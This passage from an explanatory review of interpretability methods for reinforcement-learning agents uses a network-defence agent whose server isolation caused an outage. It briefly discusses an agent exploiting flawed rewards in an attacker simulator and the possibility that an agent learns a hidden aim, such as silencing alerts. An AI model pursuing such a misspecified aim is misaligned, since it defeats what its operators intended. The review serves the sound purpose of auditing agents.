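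Four combinations are easy to run, but the number doubles with each added input and exceeds a billion at 30 inputs. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train neural networks to predict the Shapley values. The predictions would be exact with enough network capacity and perfect training, but in practice they are approximate, and the reviewer would be relying on a second learned model to explain the first.

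### What it means to remove an input

A network needs a number for every input, so "removing" an input means replacing its value with another, and the attribution scores depend on the replacement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to choices like this that researchers leave unstated.

Beechey and colleagues compare two ways of filling in missing inputs. Suppose the defence agent ignores the clock and isolates any server with a large transfer. Suppose also that one situation in ten is at night, and that transfers are always large at night and never by day. With neither reading, the estimated probability of isolation is 0.1. The conditional approach fills in values that normally accompany the known ones. If the clock shows night, it fills in a large transfer, so either reading alone raises the probability to 1. Each reading therefore gets a Shapley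 value of 0.45, half the credit, even though the agent never uses the clock.

The marginal approach draws the missing value from all situations, regardless of what is known. It gives the clock 0 and the volume 0.9, which correctly reflects what the agent reads. But it requires giving the agent combinations it has never met, such as a huge transfer at noon, and a neural network may respond to those in ways that reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional approach for this reason. A reviewer still needs the marginal approach to find out which reading the agent used, rather than which readings carried the information.

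Inputs that rise and fall together cause a further problem when the company retrains its agent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. Equally good models can rely on such inputs in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same across those models must be wrong about some of them unless it leaves those inputs unranked. This matters less for an incident review, which concerns only the agent that was running that night.

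### Explaining an action and explaining its outcome

The inputs that led the agent to isolate the server may differ from those that led to the outage. Beechey and colleagues separate three things that Shapley values can explain: the agent's behaviour (the probability of an action), the outcome (the return it then receives) and a prediction (an estimate of that return). For an outcome, *v*(*C*) is the expected return if the agent sees only the readings in *C* in the situation under review but sees all readings in every other situation.

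In their example, a car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. At the first junction, left and right lead to the destination by equally long routes. The direction on the sign influences which way the car turns but not its return, because either turn earns the same. At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The correct turn brings a return of 9 and the wrong one −1. A car choosing at random would average 4, so the direction on the sign adds 5 points to the return.

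The same distinction could matter for the database server. Suppose that only the volume reading affects the decision, and that if it had been missing at 2:14, the agent would have waited and isolated the server at 2:15, when the reading returned. The reading gets all the credit for the action at 2:14, but it brought the outage forward by only a minute, which accounts for about 0.3 of the 33 points lost.

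The inputs that affect an agent's predictions can differ from those that affect its behaviour or its outcomes. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws. Its expected return is zero in every position, so no square helps to predict it. But when the opponent has two marks in a row, those marks matter greatly to the outcome because the agent must block them. Some researchers have applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, to an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues warn that this explains a prediction, and that treating it as an explanation of behaviour risks misunderstanding the agent.

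They also caution that Shapley values show neither causal mechanisms nor an agent's internal reasoning, and that people easily read too much into them. For example, in their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, 2023), they accidentally swapped the contributions of a taxi's two coordinates and then interpreted the swapped values, an error the later paper corrects.

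*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied SHAP to agents that defend a simulated network. Information about the attacker's access scored highest, followed by the attacker's scans, and the agent's own previous action scored lowest. Removing the previous action still hurt the agents' performance noticeably, so even the lowest-scoring input can matter.

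### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain what an agent is doing. Of the 90 papers in their pool, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about agents' behaviour, and these contained 46 claims. All 46 treated the salient areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental support, which came from saliency maps of additional runs of the game for one claim and from changing what appeared on the screen for the other two. Some claims were untestable, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone could disprove that the agent had misunderstood what it saw.

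They recommend a template that makes a claim falsifiable:

> {Concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

For the Breakout tunnel, the claim is that salient bricks show the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and so moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The researcher then changes the game in a way that preserves the concept and checks whether the saliency follows it. Blurring pixels isn't enough, because the game would never produce the blurred screen. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit, and applied gradient saliency, perturbation saliency and a method that masks whole objects.

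In the Breakout test, the researchers slid the wall of bricks sideways, along with the tunnel through it. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about equally salient. Instead, it became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. This counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are, though it may still have learned to dig in one particular place.

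The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, to differing degrees, usually because it died early. Yet the saliency of the score changed over time in almost the same way as in the unaltered game. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and all but one were statistically insignificant.

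Changing the score display hurt the agent's play, so the saliency map correctly marked it as important. But the amount of saliency barely predicted how much harm each change would do. Some mismatch is expected because saliency concerns a single decision, while reward builds up over hundreds.

In the third test, also in Amidar, enemies had seemed more salient in the maps when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak for all five enemies. The correlation was statistically clear for only two, and for one of those, saliency rose with distance. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations were close to zero, between −0.063 and 0.039.

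Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour, not for explaining it. They tested one type of agent on two games, but the template applies more widely. For the defence agent, a claim might be that the transfer volume is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise bulk copying of data and therefore isolates the server that sends it. The claim is false if the agent ignores an equally large transfer from a file server.

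### An impossibility result

SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, have a property called completeness, which means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline set of inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that completeness, together with a linearity condition, can make the scores useless for predicting what happens when an input changes.

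The case of a single input shows why. Completeness then fixes the score entirely:

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Suppose the probability of isolation was 0.9 at last night's transfer volume of 400 gigabytes and averages 0.1 over all volumes, so the score is 0.8. If the agent's probability of isolation rises with volume, a slightly smaller backup would have been less likely to trigger isolation. But an agent whose probability peaks at a smaller volume and is already falling by 400 gigabytes can get the same score, and for that agent a slightly smaller backup would have made isolation more likely.

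The theorem covers many inputs and any two rival hypotheses about a model's behaviour near the input in question, such as "rising" and "falling". Consider any test that sees only the attribution. Its specificity is how reliably it accepts "rising" when that is true, and its sensitivity is how reliably it rejects "rising" when the truth is "falling", each in the worst case. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

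A coin flip achieves 0.5 on each. The proof starts with two models that match the rival hypotheses near the input, then changes each one far from that input until both have the same score.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the inputs vary continuously, so the theorem does not cover on-off alerts. They also assume that the models are flexible enough to bend in this way, as ordinary neural networks are. The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks might be better behaved. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients almost always did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much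 better on tables, but not on images.

They propose querying the model directly. With ten inputs, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The test gives no false alarms and catches over 90% of real effects, provided that the output cannot change faster than a known rate. To find out whether a backup 10% smaller would have triggered the isolation, the reviewer can run the agent on that input without using an attribution method.

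### Attribution as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this. An agent may receive hundreds of readings, and scores can help a reviewer decide which to vary first. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, used gradient saliency as an additional check on hypotheses formed by other means. It first confirmed that the saliency maps changed when the network's parameters or training data were random, because a map that stays the same cannot reflect what the network has learned. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and uses saliency to measure systematically how agents' attention changes.

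Recent tests suggest that the choice of method matters. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 failures by language models. It compared gradients with relevance propagation, which passes the output's score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. Changing inputs that relevance propagation picked out fixed every failure, whereas gradients missed some. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no method was best in all its tests on tables of data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that an attacker can also manipulate attributions, since changes too small to see can alter an image's saliency map.

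Researchers have lacked complex systems that they understand well enough to check attributions against. Maier and colleagues have built one by recreating the Atari console in a form that lets gradients pass through it. Their version matches a reference emulator exactly on 64 games, so they can compare an attribution with what the console computed. A neural network that learns to play on it would be as hard to interpret as before.

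Without such a standard, researchers can at least test whether an agent needs the inputs that score highly. Kim and Park (2026) did this in *IMPACT-VLA* for a policy that controls a simulated robot arm using two camera views, readings of the arm's position and a written instruction. They divided each run into phases, replaced chosen inputs during chosen phases, and let the run finish. The results therefore included the later effects of the altered actions, which a test of a single decision would miss.

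Over 30 tasks, Kim and Park replaced the highest-ranked inputs and measured how much of its success the robot lost. Ranking by Shapley values from complete runs scored 0.81, ranking by removing one input at a time scored 0.78, ranking by the immediate change in action scored 0.67, and a random ranking scored 0.28. The difference between 0.81 and 0.78 was not statistically clear. When they kept only the top-ranked inputs and replaced the rest, Shapley values did better than removing one input at a time, though every method scored low.

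The two-alert problem also appeared here. In pairs of inputs that seemed able to replace each other, the later input raised the success rate by 0.025 when the earlier one was available and by 0.082 when it was not. Kim and Park had selected the pairs for this property, which exaggerates the difference, but a smaller set still showed a difference on average in fresh runs. They based each task's phases on a single successful run and left failed runs, which an incident review has to explain, to future work.

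## Which steps decided the outcome

Attribution scores explain one decision at a time, but the defence agent made a decision every minute that night. A reviewer with several hundred log entries needs to know which ones to read closely. Some methods score the steps of an episode, usually by how much the result depends on the agent's action at each step.

### Scoring a moment by its stakes

The simplest score comes from the agent's own Q-values. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the gap between the best and the worst action available there:

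$$I(s) = \max_a Q_\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

Missing a motorway exit can add half an hour to a journey, but missing a turning matters little if the next one leads to the same place just as quickly. The HIGHLIGHTS program runs the agent many times, keeps the moments with the largest gaps between the expected results of the available actions, and shows each one with the steps around it.

Amir and Amir trained three agents for different lengths of time on a version of Pac-Man. They showed 40 people summaries of two agents at a time and asked which agent they would choose to play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy; in one comparison, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips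 but felt no more certain.

The score measures how much worse the worst action would be than the best, so it can rank the wrong moments highest for review. At 2:14, the defence agent valued isolating the database server at −33 and waiting at −45, a gap of 12. In a quiet minute, it values isolating at −33 and waiting at 0, a gap of 33. Sorting the night's steps by this score would put the start of the outage below hundreds of minutes in which nothing happened.

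Amir and Amir acknowledge two other weaknesses. When an agent has many actions, the worst may be one that it would never come close to choosing. If the defence agent could shut down the entire network, for a penalty of 2,000, that option would dominate the score almost everywhere. The score also depends on the agent's own Q-values, so a badly trained agent may give a low score to moments that people would consider critical.

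### Learning which steps predict the result

Q-values are averages over possible futures, whereas an incident review concerns the one that happened. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead collects finished episodes and trains a model to predict each one's final reward from its steps. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence in order, turns each step into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, then captures similarities between steps and between whole episodes. Finally, a linear regression predicts the reward, and its coefficients give the importance of each step.

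In the main version of EDGE, these coefficients are the same for every episode, so they can show that the tenth minute usually matters, but not that it mattered in a particular episode. To find the steps that mattered in one episode, Guo and colleagues look for those closely correlated with the generally important ones.

They also introduced a test that later work adopted. It takes the longest unbroken run of highly ranked steps and replays the recorded actions up to the start of that run. The agent then acts at random until the run ends and plays normally afterward. An explanation scores better when the final reward changes more and the run is shorter.

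In a separate experiment, researchers forced random actions at the 30 steps that mattered most across many games. In Pong, this cut the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for steps chosen by other methods. In a game where a simulated runner tries to get past a blocker, the drop was 35 points, compared with 34 for the next best method.

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, wanted explanations of individual episodes for security applications. Their model predicts the final reward *r* as a weighted sum over the steps:

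$$r \approx \sum_{i=0}^{T} \theta(x_i)\, g(x_i) + b$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a recurrent network's summary of the state at step *i* and what came before it. One network, *g*, reduces it to a single number, and another, θ, gives the step a weight. The constant *b* is the same for every episode. All the networks train together until the sum matches the rewards of the recorded episodes. Because θ depends on *x*ᵢ, each episode gets its own weights. A step's importance is the size of its weight. A training penalty pushes the weights of similar episodes closer together, and a filter keeps only the half of the episode whose states correlate best with the reward.

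A large weight does not show that the agent's action at that step caused the result. The model learns to predict the outcome, and some states predict it because they are symptoms of it. In the defence agent's logs, the minute when applications first report database errors could predict the loss just as well as the minute when the agent isolated the server. The score also leaves out *g*. A step with a weight of 3 and a *g* of 0 adds nothing to the predicted reward, yet it ranks above one with a weight of 1 and a *g* of 5.

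Yu and colleagues therefore test the flagged steps by changing what the agent does there. Their measure is the relative reward difference:

$$\text{RRD} = \frac{|R_{\text{select}} - R_{\text{origin}}|}{|R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{origin}}|}$$

*R*origin is the reward in the original episode, *R*select is the reward after a random action replaces the agent's action at the flagged step, and *R*random is the reward after the same change at a randomly chosen step. Suppose the original reward is 10, changing the flagged step lowers it to 4, and changing a random step lowers it to 8. The reward drops by 6 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the RRD is 6 divided by 2, or 3. A value of 1 means the flagged step matters no more than a randomly chosen one.

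The tests of AIRS covered four applications: autonomous driving, malware mutation, selfish mining of cryptocurrency, and lateral movement through a computer network, which used both a chain of machines and a randomly generated network. In every test, AIRS had a higher RRD than three gradient methods, an attention method, linear regression, two methods that use value functions (one of them HIGHLIGHTS), and random choice.

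In the random network, AIRS led only slightly, scoring 1.07 to HIGHLIGHTS's 1.03, while five of the other methods fell below 1. Yu and colleagues argue that the raw changes in reward, 1,539 for AIRS and 1,491 for HIGHLIGHTS, show a clearer advantage. But the lead is about 3% on either measure, because the RRD is the raw change divided by 1,444, the change from a random step.

AIRS also fails when the test changes too many steps. At six steps in the mining application, or 30% of the steps in driving, every method scored below 1. Yu and colleagues suggest that a long run of random actions ends the episode early whether or not those steps were critical. For example, a car that steers at random for 300 of its 1,000 steps will probably crash. They recommend limiting explanations to a single step or a short run, which makes the method less useful for failures that build up gradually.

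A high RRD doesn't show whether the agent's action was a mistake, because the formula discards the sign. In the mining application, Yu and colleagues replaced the agent's action with a random one in each of the five states that AIRS flagged most often. The reward rose in two states and fell in three. In the driving application, they retrained the agent on the flagged steps, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100% over 500 runs. They did not retrain another agent on randomly chosen steps for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training alone.

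### A trap in CyberBattleSim

The most persuasive result from AIRS comes from CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator in which a learning agent plays an intruder trying to take over a company network. In a successful run, AIRS gave the highest weights to the last two steps, which made sense because completing the takeover earns a large bonus. In one failed run, however, it gave the highest weight to a step in the middle.

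Yu and colleagues replayed the run up to that step, substituted one random action, and let the agent continue. This time the agent took over the whole network. In the original run, it had kept attacking machines it already controlled and stopped discovering new ones. The researchers called the state where this happened a "trap".

They then looked for why the agent kept doing this and found two errors in the reward function. The simulator never subtracted the time penalty from the total reward, and the agent could earn points by using one machine it already controlled to attack another. They corrected the errors separately and together, trained a new agent each time, and measured its success over 500 runs.

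| Reward function | Success in the chain network | Success in the random network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| Time cost added | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| No reward for attacking machines already controlled | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| Both corrections | 99.7% | 92.5% |

In the random network, nearly all the improvement came from adding the time penalty. The other correction alone slightly reduced success. Yu and colleagues suggest this may be because it left the agent with too few rewards to learn from. Microsoft acknowledged both reports and labelled them enhancements to the simulator.

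AIRS itself only located the trap. The replay showed that a different action there could change the outcome. People found the explanation by watching the agent and reading the reward function, and retraining confirmed that the errors they found were harming the agent. A weight from AIRS would have been much weaker evidence without those steps.

### Learning which steps do not matter

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, look for the important steps by finding out which ones an agent can do without. They train a second agent, the mask, that sees each state and decides whether to let the first agent act or to substitute a random action. The first agent's policy stays fixed. If η is the expected total reward, the mask's training minimises

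$$\big|\,\eta(\text{agent with mask}) - \eta(\text{agent alone})\,\big|$$

A mask that never replaced the agent's actions would achieve this perfectly, so training also requires the mask to replace a minimum share of them. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action there. In Pong, the mask can replace the agent's actions with random ones while the ball is moving towards the opponent, but not when the agent is about to hit it.

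Across ten games, the masked agent's reward differed from the original by 5% on average and 15% at most. On the replay test from EDGE, StateMask did better than EDGE and two value-based methods in every game. Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos with different steps highlighted and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. Of these people, 71% chose StateMask when the agent was close to optimal and 59% when it was weaker. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that StateMask helps people understand an agent, but the question measured how plausible the explanations seemed, not how faithful they were to the agent.

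The mask can identify important steps that tests of a single step miss. If an agent can avoid a loss at either of two moments, randomising one of them makes no difference, but randomising both does, so the mask must leave at least one alone. However, the mask can miss steps whose effects cancel out. If randomising one step loses 5 points and randomising another gains 5, the mask can randomise both and mark them as unimportant, a limitation that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

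*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the mask's training by assuming that, in every state, a random action does no better on average than the agent's own. Masking then cannot raise the average reward, so the mask can be trained just to earn as much as possible, with a small bonus each time it substitutes a random action.

That assumption fails when the agent makes a mistake, which is the case that matters most in an incident review. In a replica of the company's network with no intruder, isolating the server reduces the reward by 33, while waiting doesn't reduce it. Choosing randomly between the two would therefore do better than always isolating. The simplified mask would substitute a random action at 2:14, earn a bonus, and score the moment that began the outage as unimportant. The StateMask paper had already compared the two kinds of training and found that the original version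 gave better explanations of agents that were not well trained.

RICE is mainly a method for improving agents. It resumes their training from a mixture of critical states and ordinary starting points, because starting only from critical states can make an agent overfit to them. It also rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states. Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on four simulated-robotics tasks and four applications, including CAGE Challenge 2, an exercise in autonomous network defence. Retraining from the states that the mask identified worked better than retraining from randomly chosen ones. The driving experiment with AIRS did not include this comparison.

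### Replaying the night

The tests of EDGE and AIRS are forms of counterfactual replay, which means rerunning an episode with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. The reviewer restores the simulator to the moment in question, substitutes a different action, and lets the agent choose every later action. If the agent or the network involves chance, the reviewer repeats the replay many times and compares the average outcomes.

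Doing this for every step would make the predictive model unnecessary, but Yu and colleagues rejected the idea as too slow. Exhaustive replay of 500 driving episodes took nearly six days, compared with 13 minutes for AIRS, including its training. An incident review, however, concerns only one episode. At the same speed, exhaustive replay takes about 17 minutes for one driving episode and about 27 seconds for one run in the random network. A reviewer with a reasonably fast simulator could therefore measure each step's effect instead of predicting it.

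Deciding how much to change is harder. Suppose the defence agent isolates the server whenever it observes a large transfer at night. If the reviewer makes the agent wait at 2:14, the outage starts a minute later, and if the reviewer makes it reconnect the server at 2:30, the agent isolates the server again at 2:31. Each change alone has almost no effect, even though these decisions together caused the whole outage. This is the same problem as with two alerts when either is enough, except that the substitutes are spread over time. To find the cause, the reviewer has to keep the agent from isolating the server for the entire transfer.

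The result is different for an agent that isolates the server only by an unlucky draw, with a probability of 0.001 each minute. If 400 minutes of the backup remained at 2:14 and the agent waited then, it would have a 0.999⁴⁰⁰ chance, or about 67%, of not isolating the server during the rest of the backup, so about two-thirds of the replays would have no outage. The log may show the same isolation for both agents, but the company would have to change how the first responds to large transfers, whereas it could stop the second from sampling its actions.

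The choice of alternative action matters too. Researchers substitute random actions so that one procedure works for every task, but for the defence agent, a random action might be a password reset on an unrelated machine. The reviewer wants to know what would have happened if the agent had waited, so the replay should test waiting.

Replays can also give opposite answers in different simulators. Isolation looks right in the training simulator, where one in ten such transfers is a theft, but looks like a mistake in a replica of the actual night. The training simulator shows whether isolation was a good choice under training conditions, while the replica shows whether it was needed that night.

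The replica must also include things outside the network, such as the staff. The outage ended after 40 minutes because staff reconnected the server, so a replica without staff might produce an outage that lasts all night. The reviewer cannot experiment on the live network instead, because that could cause another outage. In a real inquiry, the company may not have saved enough of the network's state to build a replica.

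### Looking ahead from one moment

Forward simulation uses the same tools before an action takes effect. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. Its method, SPOT, draws *N* actions from the agent's policy, groups identical ones, and uses a simulator to find the state that each distinct action leads to. It repeats this at every new state until the tree reaches a chosen depth. SPOT labels each branch with the number of times the policy chose that action.

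A person can then compare two paths. One follows the most frequent action at every step. The other starts with the second most frequent action, then follows the most frequent action at each later step. SPOT compares rewards, value estimates and other signals along the two paths and turns the result into a label for a human operator: trust the agent's choice, watch it, or intervene.

Gozlan and Goldman prove two theorems about the tree. First, if the policy has a single most probable action, the chance that it is also the most frequent in the sample approaches 1 as *N* grows. Second, as the policy's preferences among *k* actions become equal, the chance that the most frequent action in the sample differs from the policy's most probable one approaches (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 75% for four actions. The theorems describe how well the sample reflects the policy's preferences, but they guarantee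 nothing about the predicted futures, which depend on the simulator. If an agent outputs its probabilities, the most probable action is available without sampling.

If the policy isolates the database server with probability 0.001, a sample of 100 actions has about a 90% chance of not including isolation, and the tree would then have no branch for the action that caused the outage. For an agent that learns Q-values, SPOT first converts them into probabilities with a softmax. If the Q-values for isolating and waiting differ by 12, waiting gets a probability of about 6 in a million, so the tree would almost certainly have no branch for it. If the engineers had used rewards one-tenth the size, the agent would behave the same way, but waiting would have a probability of about 23%. A reviewer can avoid both problems by adding the branch of interest by hand.

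Gozlan and Goldman demonstrated SPOT on an agent that controls traffic lights at a simulated junction. They placed a stationary vehicle on one approach, too far back for the sensors to detect the queue behind it. Since the agent's inputs looked normal, SHAP scores for those inputs did not reveal the problem. Two decisions after the blockage began, SPOT advised the operator to intervene and choose a different signal. Fifty decisions later, with the blockage still there, it advised trusting the agent.

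This shows that looking ahead can produce a warning when the current inputs look ordinary, but it's weak evidence that SPOT responded to the blockage. The warning came 10 simulated seconds after the vehicle stopped, and the tree looked only three decisions, or 15 seconds, further ahead. A count of similar warnings in normal traffic would help show whether the blockage caused this one. A simulator can predict the effects of a blockage only if it contains one, and an operator at a real junction might not know about the stalled vehicle. Gozlan and Goldman plan to test whether the explanations help operators but have not yet done so.

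With two possible actions each minute, a tree covering the 40-minute outage would end in 2⁴⁰ branches, about a trillion. SPOT also simulates each action only once at each point in the tree. If one transfer in ten is a theft, that one simulation will usually show a harmless backup, and the reviewer would not see the risk that made waiting score worse than isolating.

### From the decisive step to its cause

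The replays may establish that the isolation at 2:14 decided the outcome, and they can help show whether it was an unlikely random draw. But they cannot distinguish an agent that expects a theft from one that responds directly to volume if the two act alike in every replay. A belief map could help if engineers had trained one alongside the agent.

Records from training may also show how the agent came to favour an action. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) track how Q-values change over time in agents that play the attacker in CyberBattleSim. They also log the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between prediction and outcome that each Q-learning update reduces.

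Some agents learn repeatedly from a store of past experiences, and prioritised experience replay makes them revisit those with large errors more often. In Goel and colleagues' version, the chance of drawing an experience is proportional to roughly |δ|^0.6, where δ is the error. If we treat a whole night as one decision for the defence agent and suppose that it values waiting at −45, a harmless backup has a reward of 0 and an error of 45, while a theft has a reward of −452 and an error of −407. The theft's error is about 9 times as large, so the agent would revisit each stored theft about 9^0.6, or 3.7, times as often as each stored backup. The reviewer could use a log of these priorities to see which training experiences did most to shape the value of waiting.

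The technique is meant to speed up learning, but Goel and colleagues found that it made learning less stable in simulated networks of 100 and 500 machines. Agents trained with it also ended with lower rewards than those trained without it. The reward curves showed only that performance was poor, while the logs showed that errors stayed high for long periods, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the agent repeatedly revisiting unstable experiences.

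They suggest that the same approach could apply to defence agents, but they tested it only on simulated attackers and have not evaluated it with security practitioners. They also point out that nobody can observe the replay priorities in a deployed agent. The company would have them only if its engineers had saved them during training.

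## What the agent was aiming at

Replays and training logs can show which decision caused the outage and which experiences led the agent to favour it, but not what the agent was aiming at. The right repair depends on that aim. If the agent was trying to remove intruders, the company should give it better information about them. If it was trying to keep alerts quiet, the company should change how it trains the agent.

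### Many rewards, one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's aim from its behaviour. It reverses ordinary training by starting with a policy, or a record of what the policy did, and looking for a reward function that would make the policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, noted a basic difficulty they called degeneracy. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, just as many beliefs about what will happen fit the same Q-value.

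The simplest example is a constant reward. If isolating and waiting always earn zero, an agent that always isolates does as well as one that never does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no amount of observation can rule this reward out. Rescaling causes a similar problem, because multiplying every reward by ten changes the values from −33 and −45 to −330 and −450, and isolating still has the higher value.

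Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ without changing which policy is best:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode, the amount that each step adds for the new state cancels the amount that the next step subtracts for it. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the only term left is the potential of the starting state:

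$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every course of action from that state loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. For a numerical check, suppose γ = 0.9 and an episode lasts two steps. Isolating the server earns 0 and then −10 for the outage, while waiting earns 0 and then −20 for the expected theft. Let Φ be 5 in the starting state, 100 when the server is offline, and 0 otherwise.

| Action and reward function | First reward | Second reward | Return |
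|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate, original | 0 | −10 | −9 |
| Wait, original | 0 | −20 | −18 |
| Isolate, shaped | 85 | −110 | −14 |
| Wait, shaped | −5 | −20 | −23 |

Isolating scores 9 points more than waiting under both reward functions. But the shaped function gives 85 points for taking the database offline, and a reviewer who saw only that number might conclude that the agent was seeking outages. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from this kind of shaping and rescaling, no change to the reward preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

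### What unlimited data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an observer still can't determine after learning the whole policy. If the agent always takes a best action, the observer learns which actions are best in each state but not by how much. For example, if isolating has a value of −33, waiting could have a value of −34, −45 or −4,500.

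An observer can learn more from an agent that samples its actions. If the probabilities come from a softmax over the agent's Q-values, and the observer knows how random the agent is, they show how far apart two actions' Q-values are, which removes the ambiguity from rescaling. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also explains that the ambiguity from potential shaping remains. The observer also can't distinguish between reward functions that give each action the same average reward, because an action's value depends on its reward only through that average.

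Suppose each night is one decision and a theft follows one wait in ten. A reward of −500 for each theft then averages −50 per wait, the same as a reward of −50 for every wait, whether or not a theft follows. No record of behaviour in that network can show which reward the agent is pursuing. In a network without thefts, however, waiting carries no penalty under the first reward but still carries a penalty of 50 under the second. If the outage caused by isolating carries a penalty of 33, the agent does better to wait under the first reward and to isolate under the second.

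Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an observer infers a reward function in one environment and uses it in another, where some actions have different probabilities of leading to each outcome. Whatever average rewards we choose for those actions in the second environment, some reward function produces them and still fits all the data. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on what follows an action, as a penalty for theft does.

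A log contains less information than a policy because it covers only the states the agent visited. The reward in other states could be almost anything, as long as it would not have made going there a better choice.

### Separating a goal from the way of pursuing it

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. An observer who is wrong about this can infer the wrong aim. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership (−1), exercise (−16) and enjoy the results (30), and who divides any reward *t* steps away by 1 + *t*. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home. An observer who assumed exponential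 discounting would have to conclude that the person values buying the membership for its own sake.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without any such assumption. They wrote about people, but the argument applies to any policy. They call whatever turns a reward into a policy a planner, and describe an agent as a pair (*p*, *R*) of planner and reward, with *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees only π and has to infer both parts. At least three pairs fit every policy perfectly:

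- a planner that ignores its reward and always produces π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

If a goal and a way of choosing actions together fit an agent's behaviour, reversing both gives another pair that fits. Behaviour alone therefore can't distinguish a defence agent that skilfully protects the network from one that aims to ruin it and gets every decision exactly wrong.

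Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Since π is easy to compute from any pair, no pair can be much simpler than π. The three pairs above add very little to π, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases would need far more detail, though the claim that it must be more complex is a conjecture. The argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the right answer is short.

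Observing the agent in more environments may not remove this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that can't come from the observations alone, such as a view of what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions.

### Two aims for the defence agent

The engineers who trained an agent have some of that outside knowledge. They know which reward they used and that training pushed the agent to earn more of it, so they have little reason to consider that it might be trying to do badly and failing every time. But the agent may still have learned an aim that differs from that reward.

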